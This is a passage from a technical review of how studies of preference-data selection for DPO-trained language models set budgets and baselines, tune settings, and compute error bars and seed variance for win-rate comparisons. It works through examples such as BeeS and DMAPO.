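Benchmark accuracy is the most common check, but the type of benchmark matters. The tests that Oh and colleagues used offer a fixed set of answers, and the software picks the one with the highest length-adjusted probability under the model, so the model never has to write anything. A policy that ends every reply immediately could still rank the options correctly and keep its score, so an unmarked cell in the table of win rates might contain such a policy. It would score zero on tests like GSM8K, where the policy has to write out a solution.

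The average answer length and the share of empty answers are trivial to compute, and checking them would have revealed the problem with the Gemma-2B run by step 200. Reading a few dozen answers would have caught the Llama policy that replied about elections. Measuring the win rate with a judge that did not label the data helps when the judge and the labelling model make different mistakes. It also helps to evaluate at several points during training and report each seed separately, because often only one run in three collapses, and averaging makes this look like a moderate loss in every run.

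## Which baselines and budgets make a comparison fair?

A selected subset and the baseline it competes with are never equal in every respect, so researchers have to decide what to hold equal. There are four candidates:

- the number of different pairs the policy trains on;
- the number of labels that someone had to buy or produce;
- the number of gradient steps, which is the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the pairs per step;
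- the total compute, including what the selection itself used.

Two strategies can use the same number of labels but train on very different numbers of pairs, or vice versa. Xu and colleagues collected 300 labels per round, but their Llama policy trained on about 1,000 pairs. BeeS, by contrast, needs about 60,000 labelled pairs to select the 6,000 it trains on.

### What the 6,000 pairs cost

The table applies the four budgets to the 8-billion-parameter Llama runs of Deng and colleagues. The step counts assume 64 pairs per step, and the compute figures are estimates.

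| | 6,000 pairs chosen by BeeS | 6,000 random pairs | All 60,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 6,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Labels needed | 60,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Gradient steps | 188 | 188 | 1,875 |
| Compute, in thousands of forward passes | 159 | 48 | 480 |

A forward pass here means running the 8-billion-parameter model once over a pair. Computing a gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and DPO also runs the starting model once over each pair, so training on a pair takes the equivalent of four forward passes per epoch, or eight over two epochs. BeeS also scores all 60,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter reward model (60,000 forward passes) and with a 3-billion-parameter model before and after tuning (the equivalent of 45,000). Tuning that smaller model on 2,000 pairs adds the equivalent of about 6,000.

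By this estimate, BeeS uses more than twice as much compute for selection as for training. Its total is still only a third of the compute used by the full-set run, which took about nine hours on four A100 GPUs. But that total would have been enough to train on about 20,000 random pairs, a baseline Deng and colleagues did not run. Since 6,000 random pairs did worse than the full set in all four settings, 20,000 might well have done better than 6,000.

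Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, write the budget as

$$C_T(S)+\sum_{x\in D} C_v(x)\le K,$$

where $C_T(S)$ is the cost of training on the subset $S$, $C_v(x)$ is the cost of scoring one example, and $K$ is the compute available. The sum runs over the whole pool $D$, because a rule has to score the examples it rejects as well as those it keeps. They trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on instruction data, which consists of prompts with model answers rather than preference pairs. The expensive selection methods almost never gave the best result for the compute. By their estimate, a method that needs one forward pass per example pays off only if the trained model is about five times as large as the selecting model, and a method that needs gradients only if it is ten times as large.

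The reward model in BeeS is as large as the policy, so by that standard it uses too much compute. But the ratios may not carry over to preference data, and the compute per training run falls if several runs share the scores. The margins in BeeS don't depend on the policy, so scoring UltraFeedback once is enough for any number of models. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, also recommends spreading the compute used for selection, by selecting data with a small model and training larger ones on it. According to the survey, without such savings, simple heuristics or even random sampling are more efficient when compute is limited.

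In a rare direct measurement, Qi and colleagues found that training on the full set took 51.8% longer than using their selected 10%. Training on a tenth of the pairs should by itself be about ten times as fast, so the time they report for the selected 10% presumably includes computing the margins.

Which budget to hold equal depends on what is scarce and what the comparison is for. If people have to write the labels, each method should get the same number of labels, and the 20-fold difference in running time between active and random sampling may not matter. If a public dataset already has labels, each method should get the same total compute. If the aim is to find out which pairs improve a policy more, the number of pairs and the number of training steps should both be equal. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) fixes only the number of examples processed,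 counting repeats. A small subset used many times can then be compared with a large one used once, so the method has to choose the subset's size as well as its contents.

### Why might 60,000 pairs do worse than 6,000?

Deng and colleagues trained on every subset and on the full set for two epochs, with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, so the full-set run had ten times as many steps. There are at least three possible reasons why BeeS beat the full set. The full set may contain harmful pairs, the longer run may have continued past its best point, or the learning rate may not suit a run of that length.

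Overtraining is a realistic possibility. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, using seven values of $\beta$. They measured the win rate several times within one epoch. When $\beta$ was small, which let the policy move far from the starting model, most runs peaked in the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse. Two full epochs would have taken such runs well past their peak.

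A few extra runs could separate the explanations:

| Extra run | Likely problem if it beats the original full-set run |
|---|---|
| The full-set run, evaluated at earlier checkpoints | Too many steps |
| Random subsets of 12,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs, two epochs each | Too many steps |
| All 60,000 pairs at several other learning rates | Unsuitable learning rate |
| All pairs except the 6,000 that BeeS ranks lowest | Harmful pairs |

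Earlier checkpoints require no new training, but they differ from a finished short run in their learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rose during the first 10% of each run, so the full-set run reached its peak rate at about step 188, just as the subset run was ending. Random subsets avoid this problem because each run completes its own schedule. On average, they also have the same mix of good and bad pairs as the full set, so a better result than the full set's would have to come from shorter training.

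The last run in the table tests pair quality most directly. It removes the lowest-ranked 10% of pairs, which shortens training by only 10%. If the win rate clearly rises, and removing 6,000 random pairs has no such effect, the lowest-ranked pairs were lowering the win rate.

Too many steps and too high a learning rate are harder to tell apart, since both can move the policy too far. If a run with a lower rate only matches the original run's best checkpoint, stopping the original run earlier would have been enough, but if it clearly beats every checkpoint, the original rate was a poor choice. One could also equalise the steps by training on the 6,000 pairs for 20 epochs, but that much repetition could cause memorisation and put the subset at a different disadvantage.

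### What each baseline isolates

The difference between a selected subset and the full set has two parts:

$$W_{\text{selected}}-W_{\text{full}}=(W_{\text{selected}}-W_{\text{random}})+(W_{\text{random}}-W_{\text{full}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of choosing these pairs rather than others, with the number of pairs and steps held equal. The second is the effect of using less data and training for fewer steps. We need a random baseline to separate these effects, and a full-set baseline to tell whether discarding data helped.

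An additional experiment by Qi and colleagues shows why a comparison should include both a random subset and the full dataset. They trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and measured accuracy on a standard test. Accuracy was 70.5% with the selected 10% of the data, 68.0% with a random 10% and 71.1% with the full set. Without the random subset, careful selection would seem to be the reason a tenth of the data does almost as well as all of it. But a random tenth is only 3.1 points below the full set, and selection recovers 2.5 of those points. If the full set were left out, readers would see a gain of 2.5 points and not know that using all the data is still slightly better.

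A fair comparison includes several subset sizes, with a new random baseline for each, because size also affects the result. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) reports that random subsets of instruction data often match or beat popular selection methods, especially as the budget grows. Some convergence is inevitable because large subsets of the same pool share many examples, and at 100% of the pool they are identical.

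The same paper criticizes many studies for leaving out the untrained model. For preference data, that is the starting model. Every table should include it, because a selection strategy can beat both the random subset and the full set just by damaging the model less.

### Tuning only one side

Suppose researchers try 24 combinations of settings for their own selection rule and use the default settings for the random baseline. Even if all 24 were equally good and their win rates differed only by noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about two points above the average. If some settings really are better, the advantage would be larger.

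In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) found that many published differences between losses disappeared after equal tuning, although some remained for the larger models. They compared DPO with seven related losses on the same data and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. Adding and tuning one raised their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 and 8.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, even though the learning rate had already been tuned. On Reddit summaries, ASFT gained 43 points and reached 87%, while the other losses reached 90% to 93%.

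BeeS beat training on the full set by 1.4 to 4.1 points of length-controlled win rate. Tuning $\beta$ may matter less for DPO than tuning did for ASFT, because DPO's usual $\beta$ of 0.1 is probably closer to its best value than ASFT's untuned setting was. But nobody has shown that tuning $\beta$ would change the win rate by less than BeeS's lead.

Researchers usually try to make a comparison fair by using the same settings for every selection strategy. For example, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) lists an identical training configuration, subset size and evaluation as its "fairness controls". This rules out deliberate favouritism, but a single training configuration can still suit some subsets better than others.

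That is a particular risk with $\beta$. The weight of a pair in the DPO gradient is $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is its current implicit margin. Suppose one pair has a margin of 10 and another has a margin of 40. At $\beta=0.1$ their weights are 0.27 and 0.018, so the first counts 15 times as much. At $\beta=0.01$ the weights are 0.48 and 0.40, so they count almost equally. A larger $\beta$ therefore acts partly as data selection during training, because it gives little weight to pairs that the policy already separates well. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes this effect and concludes that $\beta$ is difficult to tune because its best value depends on the distribution of the gaps.

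*β-DPO* (2024) found that a small $\beta$ worked better on datasets where the two responses were close in quality, but led to overfitting on datasets where they were far apart. If wide-margin and near-zero-margin selection rules are compared at a single $\beta$, the result may therefore partly reflect how well that $\beta$ suits each rule.

The thorough solution is to run the same search for every strategy and choose the settings on prompts outside the benchmark. With 24 combinations of settings and five strategies, this takes 120 runs. Tuning on the random subset and using those settings for every strategy takes fewer runs. This favours the random baseline, so a win for the selected subset is more convincing, but a loss might only mean that the settings were wrong for that subset.

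If win rates rise and then fall during training, reporting the best checkpoint for one strategy and the last for another favors the first strategy. Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing checkpoints, since it can keep falling after the win rate has peaked. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call it unreliable for early stopping. Having a judge score responses to a small, separate set of prompts would work better, as long as every strategy has the same number of checkpoints to choose from.

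### A worked case: keeping 1,871 of 54,236 answers

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the necessary baselines than most studies. Its method, DMAPO, selects single answers rather than pairs. It trains with KTO, a method related to DPO that raises the probability of answers labelled desirable and lowers it for those labelled undesirable.

Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of the Qwen3-8B model then scored every answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 from all three scores. DMAPO keeps an answer as desirable if every score is at least 7, and as undesirable if every score is at most 4. In both cases the variance of the three scores must also be below 2.5. This left 951 desirable and 920 undesirable answers,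 or 3.45% of all answers.

The scores are averages over four seeds, except for the starting model. IFEval is the share of 541 prompts on which the answer follows instructions that software can check. The last column is a score based on Qwen's labels.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | LC win rate | IFEval | Qwen-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.41 | 93.2 | 52.7 | |
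| Random answers | 1,871 | 7.10 | 91.6 | 52.8 | 78.3 |
| Helpfulness score only | 1,871 | 7.18 | 92.0 | 53.2 | 86.0 |
| No variance limit | 4,297 | 7.24 | 92.1 | 53.6 | 77.5 |
| No variance limit, random sample | 1,871 | 7.20 | 91.8 | 53.3 | 80.2 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 90.7 |
| All answers | 54,236 | 7.05 | | | 72.1 |

The win rates use AlpacaEval's prompts but compare answers with those of text-davinci-003, which is why they are all close to the ceiling.

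DMAPO beats the full set by 0.45 points on MT-Bench. Of this, 0.40 is its lead over the random subset, and only 0.05 comes from using less data. The full-set run took 29 times as many steps but did about as well as the random subset, so training length doesn't explain DMAPO's lead.

Most of DMAPO's lead over random answers on MT-Bench comes from avoiding damage to the starting model. Training on random answers lowered that model's score by 0.31, while DMAPO raised it by 0.09. Six of the seven established training methods in the study also lowered the score. All of them used the same learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, and Yao and colleagues report no search for a better one. That rate may have been too high, in which case a lower one could have helped the random subset more than it helped DMAPO. The IFEval results are better evidence of a real improvement, since DMAPO gained 4.6 points over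 the starting model and random answers gained 0.1.

The ablations also have problems. KTO needs every answer labelled desirable or undesirable, but most of the pool scored between 4 and 7, and Yao and colleagues don't explain how they labelled such answers in the random subset. DMAPO's advantage could come from clearer labels as much as from better examples. The helpfulness-only subset contains the 1,871 answers with the highest scores. Taken literally, this means it has no undesirable answers, so the ablation would change more than the number of evaluators.

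The variance ablation is also puzzling. If the scores are whole numbers, three scores between 7 and 10 have a variance above 2.5 only when two are at one end of the range and the third is at the other, such as 7, 7 and 10. The same is true of scores between 1 and 4. Removing the variance limit more than doubled the number of accepted answers, to 4,297, so over half of them would need such scores. Yet the median variance in the pool was zero.

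DMAPO also had more chances to find good settings. Yao and colleagues tried six acceptance rates and five limits on the deduction for flaws, and reported the results on MT-Bench itself. The published settings scored highest in both cases. Accepting 5% of the answers gave 7.25, and accepting 1% gave 7.18. But replacing the Qwen evaluators with GPT-4o-mini changed about a quarter of the selected answers and still gave 7.46, so the result doesn't depend on one subset that happened to score well.

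### Who judged DMAPO?

The Qwen-based score compares the trained model's log-probabilities with the starting model's on 129 validation prompts, using labels from the same evaluator family that filtered the training data. Yao and colleagues treat it only as a check that the policy learned those labels, and their results support that caution. KTO scored 36.4% when trained on 20,000 examples from elsewhere and 72.1% when trained on the whole unfiltered pool, but training on the whole pool gave a lower score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4o graded (7.05 compared with 7.25).

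For independent evidence, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 compared DMAPO's answers with those of policies trained by SimPO, ORPO and REINFORCE++. The figures are wins minus losses, in percentage points:

| Opponent | GPT-4o, 129 validation prompts | Claude, 129 validation prompts | GPT-4o, 200 prompts from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 23.3 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 27.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.8 | 30.2 | 28.0 |

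The two independent judges largely agree, and their ratings of the opponents are quite different from the Qwen-based score. On that score, SimPO gets 87.6%, just behind DMAPO, and ORPO is much lower at 55.8%. The independent judges rate SimPO and ORPO with little difference between them.

However, these opponents differ from DMAPO in training loss, data source and number of examples. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a head-to-head test against the random subset of the same size, which would isolate the effect of selection. In the closest substitute, Yao and colleagues kept each loss fixed and replaced the usual 10,000 training pairs with 742 pairs built from DMAPO's answers. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.08 to 7.35 for DPO and from 7.23 to 7.38 for SimPO, but fell from 7.42 to 7.32 for ORPO.

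Despite its small training set, DMAPO took 13.8 A100-hours (13.2 to write and score the answers and 0.6 to train), while DPO on 10,000 existing pairs took 2.0 in total. At the reported rates, 13.8 hours would be enough to write, score and train on roughly 32,000 random answers. Using that many would probably not have helped at this learning rate, since MT-Bench scores were about the same with 1,871 random answers as with all 54,236.

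When Yao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the filter kept almost the same share of answers, but the MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80. They report no random subset for this model. For Mistral, the policies trained on random answers already exist, so the missing head-to-head test would take only a few hundred more judgments.

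## How large must a difference be to count?

Two policies trained on equally good data will rarely get exactly the same win rate, because the training seed, the sampled answers and the choice of prompts each change it a little. A gap between two selection strategies is evidence that one is better only if it is clearly larger than this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that researchers commonly print the highest score in bold without testing whether chance could explain the lead. The AlpacaEval 2 results that Deng and colleagues report for BeeS also have no error bars.

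### Three sources of variation

The first source of variation is the choice of prompts. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are a sample of what people might ask, and a different 805 would suit some policies slightly better. The second is randomness in the answers and verdicts, since the policy samples its words and the judge may not give the same verdict twice. *SGDPO* (2025) reports a test in which a GPT judge scored identical answers repeatedly. The scores were fairly stable on MT-Bench but varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2. The third source is the training seed.

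Suppose researchers train $R$ policies with different seeds and sample $K$ answers from each to every one of $n$ prompts. The standard error (SE) of the average win rate, which is its typical distance from the true value, is then roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{nKR}+\frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{R},$$

where each $V$ is the variance from one source. Adding prompts shrinks the first two terms but not the third.

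Many evaluations estimate the error with a bootstrap, which draws 805 prompts with replacement from the original 805, recomputes the win rate, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results is the estimated error. Each prompt keeps the answer and verdict it received, so the spread includes both the first and second sources but can't separate them. It misses the third source completely because all 805 answers come from one training run. If that run scored two points higher than usual by luck, the same two points are built into every resample.

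Repeating the training on a fixed set of prompts measures how much the result varies across runs, but not how it would change with other prompts. For this reason, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises studies that report only the spread across runs.

### The error from 805 prompts

If the judge only names a winner, each prompt scores 1 or 0. With a true win rate of $W$, a single score has variance $W(1-W)$, and the average of $n$ independent scores has a variance $n$ times smaller. Therefore

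$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}.$$

With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is 1.8 percentage points at 50% and 1.4 at 20%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so for a measured win rate of 20% it runs from roughly 17% to 23%.

AlpacaEval averages probabilities instead of votes, which can only reduce the error. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the variance of the scores is at most $W-W^2$, which is the variance of votes. If the judge's probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error would be 1.0 point instead of 1.8. Anyone who has the 805 scores can calculate their variance directly.

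The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller found that the error on one reading test was three times as large when related questions were treated as groups. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each of 250 topics. If the scores within a topic have a correlation of 0.3, the true error is about 14% larger than the formula gives for 500 prompts. Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgments are two verdicts on each of the 500 prompts, so they don't count as 1,000 prompts.

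### Two policies on the same prompts

The error of a difference is usually smaller than one would expect from the errors of the two win rates. A prompt on which the reference response is excellent lowers both policies' scores, and this shared effect cancels when one subtracts them prompt by prompt. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two policies' scores, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}.$$

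If two policies have win rates near 20% and their results are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so the difference must exceed 3.9 points to be significant at the 95% level. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the threshold to 2.8.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference was usually close to the variance of one model's own score, as $\rho=0.5$ implies. However, Wang's main examples are coding and mathematics tests, where answers are right or wrong. Two policies with the same starting model may more often do badly on the same prompts, which would raise the correlation, but the randomness in each policy's answers is independent, which limits it.

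Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the random error from sampling answers. When Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, the error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from sampling answers. Extra answers help less in Miller's example. If the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the sampling temperature is not a substitute, because it changes the policy under test and, as Miller shows, can increase the differences between questions, which resampling cannot remove.

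A threshold of 2.8 points doesn't mean that the benchmark reliably detects a difference of 2.8 points. If that is the true difference, chance will push the measured one below the threshold half the time. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, one needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two policies' scores on a prompt. At win rates near 20% and a correlation of 0.5, 805 prompts are enough for a difference of about 4 points. A difference of 2 points needs about 3,100 prompts.

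Miller uses the same formula to recommend at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. However, Miller's assumed variances and correlation of 0.5 make the variance of the difference 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the example, so about 730 questions would be enough. The advice is still sensible because AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all have fewer than 1,000 prompts, and published gaps are often below 3 points.

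### Which of BeeS's gains pass?

The thresholds in the table come from the paired formula, applied to the 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with $\rho=0.5$. Each row has three differences, and the last column gives the largest of their thresholds.

| Dataset and model | BeeS minus full set, LC | BeeS minus full set, raw | BeeS minus random, LC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Base | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
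| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 1.4 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

BeeS's lead over random pairs is large enough to count in all four settings, even assuming a correlation of zero. Its lead over the full set is large enough in all four settings by raw win rate, but in only one by length-controlled win rate. Its lead over the better of the two single margins is at most 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate, and is never large enough to count.

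The thresholds are only approximate for LC scores, because the regression that adjusts for length has its own error and could make the total error larger or smaller. A bootstrap can estimate this error by repeatedly resampling the prompts, refitting the regression for both policies on each sample, and recording the difference between their LC win rates. This requires the scores and answer lengths for every prompt, not just the published averages.

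### A net win on 129 prompts

Ties need a different formula. If a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the average is the share of wins $w$ minus the share of losses $l$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

Yao and colleagues report that DMAPO won 50.4% of 129 comparisons with SimPO and lost 27.1%, a net win of 23.3 points. The standard error is 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 38 points. DMAPO's policy very probably beats SimPO's on prompts like these, but the lead could be modest or large. On the 200 prompts from another source, the net win was 24.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 points either way.

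A test this small can't support finer conclusions. When Yao and colleagues replaced the models or instructions that filter DMAPO's data, the net win over SimPO on the same 129 prompts ranged from 18.5 to 21.0 points, compared with 23.3 for the original setup. They conclude that such changes have little effect, but the results are also consistent with a loss of ten points or more. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 1,100 prompts. They acknowledge that they give no intervals for these comparisons.

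### How much does the seed add?

The analysis so far treats the trained policy as fixed. That is enough for choosing between two finished models, but a claim about a selection strategy concerns the policies it would produce across repeated training runs.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the researchers repeated a training run and changed only the seed. On a 1,000-item test, the usual sampling error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. They conclude that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to detect.

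DPO may be less sensitive to the random seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training stages on three models, with three seeds each. On all three models, DPO's results varied the least across seeds, less than those of supervised fine-tuning. However, the paper measured agreement with certain values, not win rate.

The runs of Oh and colleagues give some evidence of how much win rates vary between seeds. In the 19 comparisons where neither strategy lost more than five points of benchmark accuracy, the standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 0.1 to 12.4 points, with a median of about 2. Some of that variation is noise from sampling answers. The policy in these experiments also trains on its own new answers, so an early difference between two runs can grow in a way that it can't with a fixed dataset.

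The four-seed results for DMAPO vary less, with standard deviations of 0.4 points for DMAPO's LC win rate and 0.7 for random answers, but these win rates are above 90%, where there is little room to vary. If changing the seed shifts the log-odds of winning by the same amount at every win rate, both standard deviations would be about 1.5 points at a win rate of 20%.

The next table shows how much this matters. It gives the 95% threshold for two strategies with win rates near 20%, tested on the same 805 prompts with $\rho=0.5$:

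| Standard deviation between seeds | One run each | Three runs each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

Deng and colleagues trained one policy per configuration. Assuming a standard deviation of around 1.5 points between seeds, none of BeeS's LC gains over training on the full set is large enough to count on its own. All but one of its four gains over random pairs are large enough, and the exception is a gain of 4.9 points at win rates above 30%.

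More runs would be feasible. The full-set run took about nine hours, so a run on a tenth of the pairs should take about one. Ten seeds each for BeeS and the random baseline would take about as long as two full-set runs. Each random run should draw a new subset, so that the baseline averages over differences between subsets. For the same reason, each BeeS run should start from a new set of 2,000 pairs for the implicit margins.

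Some researchers check the variation on a small part of the study instead. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports main results from single runs. Then, on one dataset, it repeats the judging three times for one model and supervised fine-tuning with three seeds for two models. The averages were close to the original results. This takes much less work than repeating everything, but it works only if the chosen dataset is typical of the rest.

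### Three seeds and a gap of 21 points

With Gemma-2B on harmlessness and Beaver as the judge, Oh and colleagues report win rates of 0.549 ± 0.199 for random sampling and 0.759 ± 0.202 for active selection. The number after ± is the standard deviation across three seeds. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.199^2}{3}+\frac{0.202^2}{3}}=0.164,$$

or 16 points. Three runs also give only a rough idea of the standard deviation itself. To allow for this, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.8, and the threshold becomes 45 points. The gap of 21 points is less than half of that, so these runs don't show a difference.

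A gap of similar size can be conclusive when results vary little between runs. With Qwen3-1.7B on the same data and GPT-5-mini as the judge, random sampling won by 18.7 points. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 1.0, which puts the threshold at about 2.5 points.

If win rates vary by 20 points between seeds, it would take around 15 runs per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 21 points. Counting collapsed runs instead of averaging win rates doesn't help with only three seeds per strategy, because if one of the six runs collapses for reasons unrelated to the selection strategy, there is an even chance that it is one of the three random-sampling runs.

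Comparing results within each seed can help when the two sides share some of their randomness. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe internal activations in words, uses five seeds and subtracts each seed's score before DPO from its score after DPO. The gains varied across seeds by much less than their average size, so the improvement was clear. Two selection strategies share less randomness, because the same seed number does not produce the same data order when the training pairs differ. Pairing by seed may therefore achieve little unless each seed also has its own starting model.

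The spread across seeds is only part of the error. DMAPO's LC win rate of 95.5% has a standard deviation of 0.4 points over four seeds, but the formula for 805 prompts allows an error of up to 0.7 points from the prompts and answers. Its lead of 3.9 points over random answers is larger than the combined threshold, which is about 1.9 points with a correlation of 0.5.

### Picking the best of many

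The thresholds above apply to a comparison chosen in advance. If researchers try many strategies and report the best, its score is too high on average, because they picked it for a high score that was partly due to chance.

Suppose 21 strategies are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The highest of 21 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.89 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 2.6 points better than the average strategy. With five strategies, the expected advantage is 1.6 points. Errors that all the strategies share, such as those from an unusually hard set of prompts, don't add to this advantage. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the advantage of the best of 21 falls to 1.9 points.

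Xiao and colleagues compared 21 ways of pairing answers for each model. Llama Instruct's LC win rates ranged from 25% to 48%, too wide a range to be due to luck. The bias matters only when choosing among the six leading pairings, which combine a chosen answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ or the maximum with a rejected one at $\mu$, $\mu-\sigma$ or $\mu-2\sigma$.

These six also provide a rough check on the error estimates. If their errors were independent and as large as the formula allows, six equally good policies would typically spread over about 4.5 points. These spread over only 0.5 points, from 47.7% to 48.2%. The same six pairings for the Llama base model spread over 1.7 points, compared with an expected 3.5. Policies trained on such similar data probably share most of their errors, so the thresholds in this section may be too strict for them. This is probably less of a concern when comparing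 a policy trained on 6,000 pairs with one trained on 60,000, because they have less in common.

Researchers can remove the bias simply by picking the winner on half of the prompts and reporting its win rate on the other half, though this makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. They can also retrain the winner and the baseline with new seeds and report only the new runs, which removes the bias due to chance in training but not any due to chance in the choice of prompts.

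### Does a repeated pattern make up for small gaps?

The important results, however, rest on several comparisons. BeeS beat the full set in LC win rate in all four Llama settings, for Mistral-7B and for two Qwen models. If the two were equally good and the seven results independent, BeeS would have a 1 in 128 chance of winning all seven. Together, the wins are considerably stronger evidence than most of the individual gaps, and two of the gaps outside the Llama settings, 8.0 points for Mistral and 6.5 for the smaller Qwen model, are large in themselves.

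But the seven results aren't independent. Every policy answered the same 805 prompts, and the same kind of judge compared its answers with the same reference responses. If these prompts happen to suit what BeeS teaches, they will suit it for every model. BeeS's margins also don't depend on the model being trained, so the four Llama settings probably use only two selected subsets, one per dataset.

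If $k$ gaps each have a standard error of SE, and their errors have a correlation of $r$, the error of their average is

$$\mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}.$$

The four Llama gaps between BeeS and the full set average 2.4 points, and each has an error of about 1.5 points from prompts and answers. If these errors are independent, the threshold for the average is 1.5 points, and BeeS is well above it. If they are correlated at $r=0.5$, the threshold rises to about 2.4 points, roughly equal to the average. Testing more models would then help little, since even with infinitely many the threshold would be 2.1 points.

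A difference can also be too small to count even when it appears on several datasets. Qi and colleagues found that pairs with small margins beat random pairs on four datasets, by 1.1 LC points on average. Even if the four errors were independent and seeds made no difference, that average would have to reach 1.3 points to count.

Testing on new prompts addresses errors that come from the prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts for which a reward model's scores indicate strong preferences between sampled answers. They train on four preference datasets and test the policies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They report that these prompts consistently gave better results than random ones. Because the two benchmarks use different prompts, agreement between them is less likely to come from a lucky set of questions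 than agreement between seven models on one benchmark.

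## How much depends on the reference response?

Two papers that report an AlpacaEval 2 win rate may have compared their policies with answers from very different models. The standard reference responses come from GPT-4 Turbo, but the software accepts other saved answers, and many researchers supply their own. The table shows the standard set-up and four recent papers.

| | Source of the reference responses | Judge | Prompts |
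|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval's 805 |
| Najafi and Fyshe (MMPO) | the instruction-tuned model of the same size | GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged | AlpacaEval's 805 |
| *MixDPO* | a supervised model trained on the same dataset | GPT-4 Turbo | 425 from each of three preference datasets |
| Barla and colleagues (PEPO) | the starting model | not named in the main text | AlpacaEval's, apparently all 805 |
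| Yao and colleagues (DMAPO) | text-davinci-003 | not named in the main text | AlpacaEval's 805 |

Barla and colleagues probably tested PEPO on 805 prompts, judging by their error bars. They report standard errors of 1.5 points at a win rate of 76.1% and 1.2 points at 87.2%, which is what 805 win-or-lose verdicts would produce. *MixDPO* calls its measure the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, although its prompts come from other datasets. Yao and colleagues state that their configuration is not the standard one.

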